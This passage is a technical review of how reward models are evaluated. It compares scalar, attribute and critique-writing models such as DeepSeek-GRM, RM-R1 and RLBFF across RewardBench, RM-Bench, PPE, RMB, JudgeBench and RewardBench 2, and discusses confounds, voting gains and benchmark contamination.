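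Two other NVIDIA attribute models, listed as steerlm-13b and steerlm-70b, average 54.5 and 52.5, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the larger one is the HelpSteer2 model that scored 88.8 on RewardBench, a weakness in the model alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The paper states only that the outputs of multi-attribute models are compared element by element. It gives no weights for combining them, so the low scores may be due to how the five ratings were converted into a ranking.

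Reweighting the training data can also reduce style bias. Wang and colleagues trained a single-score Gemma 2 9B model on the cleaned Skywork pairs, and it scored 87.6 on RM-Bench's Easy split, 70.6 on Normal and 42.4 on Hard. They then estimated how each training pair affects the model's loss on each split, gave more weight to pairs that help on Hard, and retrained. The new scores were 73.6, 69.1 and 56.6. Hard rose by 14.2 points and Easy fell by 14.0, much as with ArmoRM but without any attribute ratings. Because the method uses RM-Bench to set the weights, some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. The score on RewardBench 2, which they hadn't used to set the weights, fell by 1.4 points.

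Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 93.7 in RewardBench's Reasoning category, but on RM-Bench pairs with matched styles it ranks only 60.2% of the Math pairs and 60.5% of the Code pairs correctly. A model that works through the solution in writing might do better on such pairs than a scalar model, but none of the nearly 40 models in the original RM-Bench study writes a critique. The first RM-Bench results for critique models date from 2025.

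RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests ten kinds of change to prompts and answers, and measures how far a model's confidence in the better answer falls. Accuracy stays the same if that confidence falls but the model still ranks the better answer first.

### PPE, RMB and JudgeBench

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, October 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The human-preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. The accuracy score excludes ties.

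The correctness part uses five existing tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (MBPP-Plus) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same model, so the errors are the model's own rather than planted. The team discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.

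PPE includes a useful test of written reasoning, because three language models judged the same pairs with two different prompts. One prompt, from Arena-Hard, tells the judge to write its own answer first and then compare. The other, from AlpacaEval, asks for little more than a verdict. These are percentages of correct choices:

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
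| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard prompt | 71 | 81 | 57 | 54 | 56 | 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval prompt | 57 | 64 | 53 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard prompt | 73 | 73 | 56 | 58 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval prompt | 66 | 66 | 56 | 52 | 56 | 59 |
| Athene-RM-70B, scalar | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
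| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, attributes | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward, Bradley-Terry (27B) | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
| Always prefers the longer answer | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

With about 512 prompts in each test, chance can't explain a gap above 6 points. Averaged over the three judges, the Arena-Hard prompt adds 16 points on MATH and 12 on MMLU-Pro, but only 3 to 4 on GPQA and MBPP-Plus and almost nothing on IFEval. The two prompts also differ in other wording, but each judge uses the same model with both, so neither the base model nor the training data can explain the gains. Writing seems to help when the judge can work out the answer itself. The GPQA questions are probably too hard for that, and IFEval requires the judge to check things such as word counts, which language models do badly in prose.

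The MBPP-Plus column is a less reliable measure of judgment. Always picking the longer answer is right 31% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would score about 69%, more than any model in the table.

The ranking also differs from RewardBench's. The 27B Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench but does no better here than GPT-4o-mini with the weaker prompt. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and ArmoRM have the same mean, close to GPT-4o-mini and Llama with the stronger prompt, but on RewardBench both were well ahead of prompted judges. Claude 3.5 beats Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by 21 points on MATH and 11 on MMLU-Pro. However, a scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, has the best mean, and the table includes no model trained to write critiques, such as CLoud.

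RMB takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some items require picking the best of several answers instead of the better of two. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's judgments determine which answer counts as better. Accuracy on RMB therefore measures agreement with those judgments, which should favour reward models trained on similar ones.

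JudgeBench, by contrast, uses only questions with objectively correct answers, taken from MMLU-Pro and the reasoning and coding tests LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so a reward model can't score well just by matching the preferences of the people or models that supplied the labels. This should favour judges that reason, and by mid-2025 the reasoning model o3-mini had the highest score, about 81%, while the best Bradley-Terry model scored 74%.

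In July 2025, an 8B Bradley-Terry model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reached 82% without writing a critique. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, doubted that one forward pass could solve such problems. Wang had worked on competing models as first author of HelpSteer2. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an unusual instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't change the correct answer. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a loss of 21 pairs. Four other Skywork models of similar size lost seven to nine pairs each.

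One of those four was a version of the same model trained on 26 million preference pairs instead of 40 million. Without the repeated letters it scored 70.1%, so the larger training set no longer gave an advantage. This suggests that the model learned something about JudgeBench's format from the extra data, though it doesn't prove that the training pairs included test questions. Skywork hasn't released the data, so nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

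### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, several of whom had built the original RewardBench, released its successor in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. In all but one category, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that wins 90% of its pairwise comparisons would win all three about 73% of the time if they were independent ($0.9^3$). The true figure should be somewhat higher, because all three use the same score for the right answer. The format alone can therefore lower a score considerably. INF-ORM scores 95.0 on the old benchmark and 76.5 on the new one.

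The six categories count equally. Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether models notice false statements. Precise Instruction Following (160) adds constraints such as avoiding the letter "u". Math (183) and Safety (450) resemble their predecessors, while Focus (495) pairs a relevant answer with three that respond to altered prompts, as in LLMBar. Ties (102), unlike the others, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

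The team tested prompted judges in two ways, asking them either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, which earned partial credit.

| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Bradley-Terry (8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
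| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| INF-ORM, scalar (70B) | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, Bradley-Terry (8B) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

An average score near 76 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, twice that of an average near 92 on the old benchmark, mainly because the Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties subsets are small.

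Judges again do best on math. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons in writing before it answers, is 12 points ahead of the best scalar model in the table there. It is also far larger, so the lead can't all be due to the written reasoning. Scalar models are ahead on Focus and Safety, although the companies' content filters may have blocked some of the judges' answers on Safety.

The scalar models' lead on Focus probably comes from their training data. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two datasets. The model trained on the Skywork pairs scored 92.3 on Focus and 62.5 on Factuality. The model trained on pairs from the Tulu 3 project, which GPT-4o had labelled, scored 76.2 and 75.4. Changing only the data thus lowered Focus by 16 points and raised Factuality by 13.

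The base model also affects scores. On the two datasets combined, a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, while one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7. A difference in base models could therefore explain all of a critique model's ten-point lead over a scalar model on Math.

The paper lists 21 leading models, the lowest of which scores 72.5. ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward are not among them, either because they scored lower or because the team didn't run them. CLoud and Critic-RM are missing too, so the table doesn't compare the attribute models of mid-2024 with the critique models that followed them.

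## April 2025: sampling many critiques for each judgment

Two months before RewardBench 2, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included a table comparing two attribute-scoring models, ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with a new critique-writing model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. The team, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, built the new model on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. They wanted accuracy to rise with the computation spent on each judgment, so they had the model judge the same answers up to 32 times and added up the scores.

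### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

DeepSeek-GRM reads the prompt and all the answers together. It first writes principles, which are criteria for that prompt, each with a percentage weight. It then critiques the answers against these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. This mixes pointwise and pairwise scoring, because each answer gets its own score but is judged alongside the others.

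In one published example, a user wants a review for a neuroscience exam, explained through analogies or metaphors. The model weights the depth of the analogies and coverage at 30% each, and clarity and appeal at 20% each. It finds more creative metaphors in the second answer and scores the first answer 8 and the second 9, which agrees with the label. A Bradley-Terry model trained for the same study prefers the first answer.

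ArmoRM's gate also changes the weights from prompt to prompt, but the model applies them by formula to a fixed list of 19 objectives. DeepSeek-GRM can write any criterion, and no formula links its weights to the final score. In one coding example, it assigns weights to correctness, readability, edge cases and efficiency, but then rates the answers on instruction adherence, usefulness, detail and relevance. The stated weights may therefore have little effect on the score.

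Asking a model for principles doesn't reliably help if it hasn't been trained to write them. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its Chat Hard accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. Keeping only principles that had led to the right ranking raised it to 77.8%, but that filter uses the test's labels, and the gain is only about eight more pairs ranked correctly. Gemma-2-27B gained more, from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with filtered ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model has to learn to write good principles.

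### Training on which answer comes out on top

Training begins with rejection sampling. DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236B chat model, judges each set of answers three times, each time writing principles, a critique and scores. The team discards every judgment that gives the wrong answer the top score, and drops prompts on which all three judgments are right, because these are too easy. For prompts the model repeatedly gets wrong, the team also collects judgments written with the right answer as a hint. Some of these hinted judgments omit the reasoning. The team then trains DeepSeek-GRM to imitate 186,000 of the remaining judgments, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples.

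Reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples follows. The model writes four judgments of the same answers. Each earns a reward of 1 if the best answer's score is strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If three of the four judgments succeed, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed one less likely. When all four succeed or all four fail, the model has no difference to learn from. Nobody grades the critique itself, so a bad argument for the right answer earns the full reward.

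### Why a model that writes gains from a second attempt

A scalar model gives the same number every time it reads the same answer, so adding up 32 runs multiplies every score by 32 and leaves the ranking unchanged. DeepSeek-GRM draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. A second run can therefore produce different principles, catch a different error and end in different scores. Suppose three runs give these:

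| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First critique | 7 | 7 |
| Second critique | 8 | 6 |
| Third critique | 6 | 7 |
| Sum | 21 | 20 |

A majority vote would not pick a winner here, because each answer has one win and the other critique is a tie. The sum favours A because the second critique preferred A by more than the third preferred B. Summing also makes ties rarer, since one critique has only ten possible scores while 32 critiques can total anywhere from 32 to 320. The team shuffles the answers before each run, so some of the position bias cancels out.

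Voting can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. Let $\mu$ be the right answer's average lead in one critique and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that lead. If the critiques are independent and the leads roughly follow a normal distribution, the sum of $k$ critiques ranks the pair correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracy is 63% for one critique, 83% for eight and 97% for 32. If the right answer trails by 0.5 on average, the same numbers of critiques give 37%, 17% and 3%.

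To filter out bad critiques, the team trained a scalar model called a meta RM, also built on Gemma-2-27B. It takes the prompt, the answers and one judgment, and estimates whether that judgment ranked the right answer first. The system keeps the 16 judgments the meta RM rates highest out of 32 and adds up the scores they gave each answer.

In one coding example, one of two JavaScript functions adds an unwanted term to a number sequence. The first critique criticizes both functions and gives each an 8. Two more critiques identify the real mistake, scoring the faulty function 5 and 7 and the correct one 9 and 10. The faulty function totals 20 and the correct one 27. The selecting model rates the uninformative tied critique at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7, so it would discard the tied one.

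### DeepSeek-GRM beside ArmoRM and Nemotron

Liu and colleagues averaged four scores, from RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE. One part of PPE tests agreement with human votes, and the other tests the ability to spot correct answers. They took the scores of the two attribute models from earlier reports and trained the 27B models themselves. "One critique" means greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word.

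| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, attributes (8B) | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, attributes | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Bradley-Terry model (27B) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise scalar model (27B) | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud, retrained (27B) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
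| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

(The paper's main table prints 69.0 for RMB with 32 critiques, but its detailed results give 69.7, which the average of 71.0 requires.)

With one critique, DeepSeek-GRM scores between the two attribute models, less than a point from either. With 32 critiques and the selecting model, it leads ArmoRM by 3.6 points and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward by 2.3. ArmoRM has less than a third as many parameters as DeepSeek-GRM and makes one pass over each answer. If answers and critiques are about 300 tokens long, writing and selecting 32 critiques takes a few hundred times as much computation as ArmoRM.

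DeepSeek-GRM also had newer training data, including the Skywork pairs and NVIDIA's October 2024 preferences, and it reads the answers side by side. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test in which language models judge research proposals, every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when it rated one proposal alone than when it compared two.

ArmoRM's RewardBench score is probably inflated, because its training data overlap with the benchmark's prompts. Without RewardBench, ArmoRM averages 62.1 on the other three scores, while DeepSeek-GRM averages 64.5 with one critique and 66.9 with selection. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ArmoRM at 66.5 on RewardBench 2, lower than any of the 21 leading models in that benchmark's own table.

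### Opposite results from the matched baselines

The Bradley-Terry model shares DeepSeek-GRM's base model and preference data, so comparing the two is a better test of what writing critiques adds. The Bradley-Terry model averages 68.6, compared with 69.9 for DeepSeek-GRM with one critique per judgment. The gaps are large on some benchmarks, where the Bradley-Terry model beats every version of DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE but does far worse on RMB.

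On PPE Correctness, the Bradley-Terry model scores 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM with one critique scores 59.8. More than half of that gap comes from the programming test MBPP-Plus, where the Bradley-Terry model scores 68.8 and DeepSeek-GRM scores 50.1. Always choosing the shorter answer would do as well on that test, so the Bradley-Terry model's lead on code may reflect a preference for short answers. On the other four tests, it is still ahead by 4.0 points on average. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness rises to 91.6 when it is given the correct solution to compare against, so its main weakness on these questions is that it can't work out the answer itself.

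DeepSeek-GRM's lead on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness. On pairs that test helpfulness, the Bradley-Terry model scores 83.0 and DeepSeek-GRM 80.5. On pairs that test harmlessness, the Bradley-Terry model scores 51.0, about what guessing would give, and DeepSeek-GRM 76.1. Critique models also gained most on safety in the study by Mahan and colleagues, and apparently in the one by Yu and colleagues. Some of DeepSeek-GRM's advantage comes from extra training material. Before reinforcement learning, leaving out either the general instruction examples or the judgments by DeepSeek-V2.5 lowered its RMB score by about 4 points. For the Bradley-Terry model, the paper's appendix mentions only preference data.

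The Bradley-Terry model's average is uncertain because either its RewardBench total or its category scores must have been swapped with those of the pairwise scalar model. Its total is listed as 81.7, but its four category scores average 87.1. The pairwise scalar model's total is listed as 87.1, but its category scores average 81.7. If the totals were swapped, the Bradley-Terry model's average is 70.0, the same as DeepSeek-GRM's with one critique.

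CLoud did no better than the Bradley-Terry average here, unlike in the original study. The retrained version used one network to write critiques and another to score them, which the original did not. The appendix also doesn't mention training the scoring network on the first network's own critiques, a step that had been essential to CLoud's gains.

### What the votes, the principles and the selecting model add

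Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes raise the average score by 3.1 points, from 67.9 with a single randomly sampled critique to 71.0. Greedy decoding also needs only one critique and averages 69.9, so the practical gain from 32 votes is 1.1 points. Eight votes average 70.6.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made voting more useful. A single random critique averaged 67.8 before and 67.9 after, but the gain from eight votes rose from 1.5 to 2.7 points. CLoud gained only 0.3 points from eight votes, because its scores barely change from one critique to another.

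Removing the principles lowers the score by 2.4 points with greedy decoding and 2.6 with eight votes. The principles make each critique better, but there is little sign that they make voting work better, since going from greedy decoding to eight votes adds 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without them. This result gives little support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that voting works because more samples bring in more principles, and so more points of view.

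The selecting model adds more than the extra votes do. The clearest evidence comes from a run in which it picked a single critique out of 32, so that no voting took place:

| | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random critique | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Selected critique, 1 of 32 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Gain from selection | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
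| Bradley-Terry model's lead over one random critique | −3.5 | 5.9 | 7.2 | −6.5 | 0.7 |

Selection helps most on the two PPE sets, where the Bradley-Terry model is strong, and hardly at all on RMB, where it is weak. We would expect this if the selecting model, a scalar model that reads the answers, were judging which answer is better and choosing a critique that agrees. The score of 72.8 therefore comes from a critique model and a scalar model combined. Adding the Bradley-Terry model's scores to DeepSeek-GRM's might have worked about as well with much less computation, but the paper reports no such test.

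Liu and colleagues also argue that sampling can replace a larger model. With 32 votes, the 27B model scores 88.5 on RewardBench, and a 671B version with greedy decoding scores 88.4. However, they trained the 671B version without reinforcement learning and on only 50,000 of the sampled judgments, so this comparison understates the benefit of a larger model.

### Whether later models gained from voting

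A majority of six votes had already raised the RewardBench score of DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, by 2.6 points, with the largest rise in Reasoning (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Reward Reasoning Model* (RRM, 2025) and *J1* then tested voting with judges trained by reinforcement learning. The PPE figures below are averages over three correctness tests for RRM and over both parts of PPE for J1.

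| | Test | Votes | Single judgment | With voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | RewardBench | 6 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 2.6 |
| RRM, 7B | RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| RRM, 32B | RewardBench | 16 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 0.7 |
| RRM, 7B | PPE | 5 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 2.1 |
| RRM, 32B | PPE | 5 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 1.0 |
| J1, 8B | PPE | 32 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 1.5 |
| J1, 70B | PPE | 32 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 |

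The gains are small, and in both papers the smaller model gains more. The gains on video are larger. In *VideoRewardBench* (2025), voting over nine samples improved a critique model trained by reinforcement learning by 14.3%, its base model by 5.5%, and scalar models not at all. An earlier benchmark for images found no benefit from voting. *VideoRewardBench* attributes this to sampling settings with so little randomness that the critiques hardly differed.

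Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured where the gains stop. They had two language models score their own solutions to mathematics, code and puzzle problems, and repeated each scoring procedure 20 times. If a procedure misranks a pair with probability $p$, its expected error splits into two parts:

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

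A pair that is misjudged 30% of the time contributes 0.09 of bias and 0.21 of variance. More sampling pushes this error rate towards 0 or 1, which removes the variance, but a pair that ends up at 1 is misjudged every time. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the error that remains as computation grows. Scoring several solutions together produced less bias than scoring each alone, though on code, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups.

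Using different judges doesn't remove the shared mistakes either. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of AI agents that operate a computer. Running the same judge again reverses 6% to 9% of its verdicts, yet a majority vote among the three best judges beats the best single judge by only about a point, because the three tend to fail on the same cases.

Part of the benefit of voting is a finer scale, and a model can get that in one pass. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model that writes no critique and reads off the probability it assigns to each score $s$ from 1 to 9:

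$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s\,p(s \mid x,y).$$

Suppose a model gives the scores 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for one answer and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for another. The most probable score is 7 for both answers, but the average scores are 7.0 and 7.3. If the model scores without writing a critique, these averages are what infinitely many votes would give. Using the most probable score instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mostly because of ties.

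The 32B version averages 74.2 on DeepSeek's four scores, higher than DeepSeek-GRM with 32 critiques and selection. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, is different from DeepSeek-GRM's, and this difference seems to matter a great deal. A model trained from the same base with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scores only 1.1 to 2.1 points lower, which would still put it at about the level of DeepSeek-GRM's best result.

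Scalar models gained even more from better data. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a Bradley-Terry model with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 73.3 on the four scores, and the 8B model built on Qwen3 averages 80.2. Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained them on 26 million preference pairs, about a hundred times as many examples as DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. They labeled some of those pairs by having several language models judge each one repeatedly and combining the verdicts. Skywork did this repeated sampling while preparing the data, so its reward models still score an answer in one pass.

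## May 2025 to 2026: reasoning by reinforcement learning, and principles without critiques

DeepSeek-GRM uses extra computation to write many separate critiques. From May 2025, several teams instead used the computation for one long judgment, training models with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise critique models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model classifies each prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, such as a mathematics problem, it works out its own solution and checks both answers against that solution. For a chat task, it writes principles with percentage weights, justifies them and compares the answers on each principle.

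The model first learned to reproduce about 8,700 judgments written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, each arguing for the answer labelled better. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on the Skywork pairs and on further pairs from mathematics and code, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Some versions skipped the first stage and started from models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples.

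The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, which can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The 14B model gives accuracy a weight of 40% and marks down the first answer partly for listing vision loss as a symptom. Vision loss is a known complication, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The verdict still matches the label, and training rewarded verdicts like this one in full. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, proposes supervising the evaluation process itself.

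Most of RM-R1's gain on RewardBench comes from reinforcement learning. The 32B base model scored 85.8 when prompted as a judge and 89.5 after reinforcement learning alone. Having the model write principles or a solution before judging raised the score to 90.1. Sorting prompts into two types then raised it to 90.8, and starting training with imitation raised it to 91.4. Each of these last three gains is small enough to be due to chance.

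*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a critique covering every criterion examines none of them closely. Its branch-and-rethink model judges answers in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine fixed criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety (an average of 2.5 on RM-Bench), and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and names the better one.

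Training again rewards only the verdict, with a heavy penalty for omitting part of the required format. Without the penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only an answer, which suggests that reasoning added little reward on the training pairs. The second turn does seem to help on new pairs. Removing it lowered the 14B model's score on RMB by 3.7 points, and keeping it without the choice of criteria lowered the score by up to 2.8. Adding a third or fourth turn also lowered the scores.

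### High on RewardBench, low on RM-Bench

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar (70B) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, attributes | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| ArmoRM, attributes (8B) | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model (32B) | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| Branch-and-rethink (8B) | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Branch-and-rethink (14B) | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

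INF-ORM leads the 14B branch-and-rethink model by 3 points on RewardBench but trails it by 15 on RM-Bench. The RewardBench lead may not mean much. Zhilin Wang, in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), estimates that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct, so a model scoring near 95% has little left to gain by judging better.

The RM-Bench gap may be smaller than it looks, because *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists INF-ORM at 75.4. A 10-point gap would still be much too large to put down to chance. If a model got all nine comparisons for a prompt right or all nine wrong, an RM-Bench score near 80 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and two models with unrelated mistakes would need to differ by about 3.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

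None of this shows that the reasoning caused the gap, since the models differ in base model and training data. RM-R1's developers ran a better test. They trained the same 32B base model on the same pairs to give only a verdict:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, all training pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitates reasoning, then trained on verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
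| RM-R1, reasoning then verdict | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Verdict only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Imitates reasoning, same 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

With matched data, RM-R1 scores 0.5 points higher on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB than a pairwise model that writes no critique. This baseline is not a Bradley-Terry or attribute model, and it was trained without reinforcement learning, so the gains reflect reasoning and reinforcement learning together. The RMB gain also needs some caution because a language model supplied that benchmark's labels and RM-R1 learned its criteria from Claude and o3.

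The second row answers a question that CLoud's developers had left open, whether training on a stronger model's critiques helps even if the model then writes none. Here it barely did. The model had learned from the same sample judgments as RM-R1, but without writing at test time it scored about the same as the model that had never seen them. (The later training on verdicts may have erased some of what it learned.)

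Results from newer scalar models contradict Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that such models level off on reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, from October 2024, scores 70.7 on RM-Bench and 64.3 on its Math pairs. A Bradley-Terry model that NVIDIA trained from Llama 3.3 70B on HelpSteer3, which adds science, code and other languages, scores 78.5 overall and 82.7 on Math. This model writes no text before scoring, so the 18-point rise on Math must come from the data and the base model. In the table from *Skill-RM*, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, against 85.0 for the branch-and-rethink model with the same base, a difference that could be due to chance. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 92.8, higher than any reasoning model in the table above.

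### Yes-or-no principles from human comments

A critique does two things at once: it settles what to judge an answer on, and it works through the judgment. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, come close to separating the two. The NVIDIA team trained one model that receives a principle and answers yes or no in a single token, and another that receives a principle and reasons before answering. (RLBFF stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback.)

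The principles come from HelpSteer3, where up to three people wrote a paragraph of feedback on each of two answers for each of 40,821 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 turned each paragraph into a list of principles, and marked whether the answer met each one and which words in the feedback supported this. For example, if a person praised a piece of corrected code but said it lacked inline comments, one entry would be "includes inline comments: no". The team dropped principles whose supporting words weren't in the feedback, principles that an answer met only partly, and "helpfulness", which is an overall judgment.

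The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the answer had raised a similar one, with similarity measured by a model that compares meanings. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. These have 1,414 different wordings, most commonly clarity, accuracy and relevance. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and the majority agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

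For prompt $x$, answer $y$ and principle $c$, the score compares the probabilities of the two replies:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c).$$

The ranking of two answers depends on which principle the user supplies. In the example about boiling water on Everest, if the principle is accuracy of facts, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for answer A and 0.20 for answer B, which makes the scores 2.94 and −1.39. If the principle is level of detail, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.75, which makes the scores −0.41 and 1.10, and B would rank higher. (These probabilities are invented.)

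The one-token model is a scalar reward model closely related to attribute regression, since both learn from human judgments of named qualities. The one-token model accepts any quality described in words, one at a time, rather than a fixed list of attributes.

### What naming the principle adds

The one-token model and its Bradley-Terry baseline both start from Llama 3.3 70B and make one pass over labels for the same prompts and answers. The reasoning model starts from Qwen3-32B. Two further runs of the one-token design show where its gain comes from:

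| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One token, trained and tested on helpfulness alone | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| One token, trained on all principles, tested on "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| One token, trained on all principles, a principle for each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Reasoning model, a principle for each test category | 86.2 | 81.4 |

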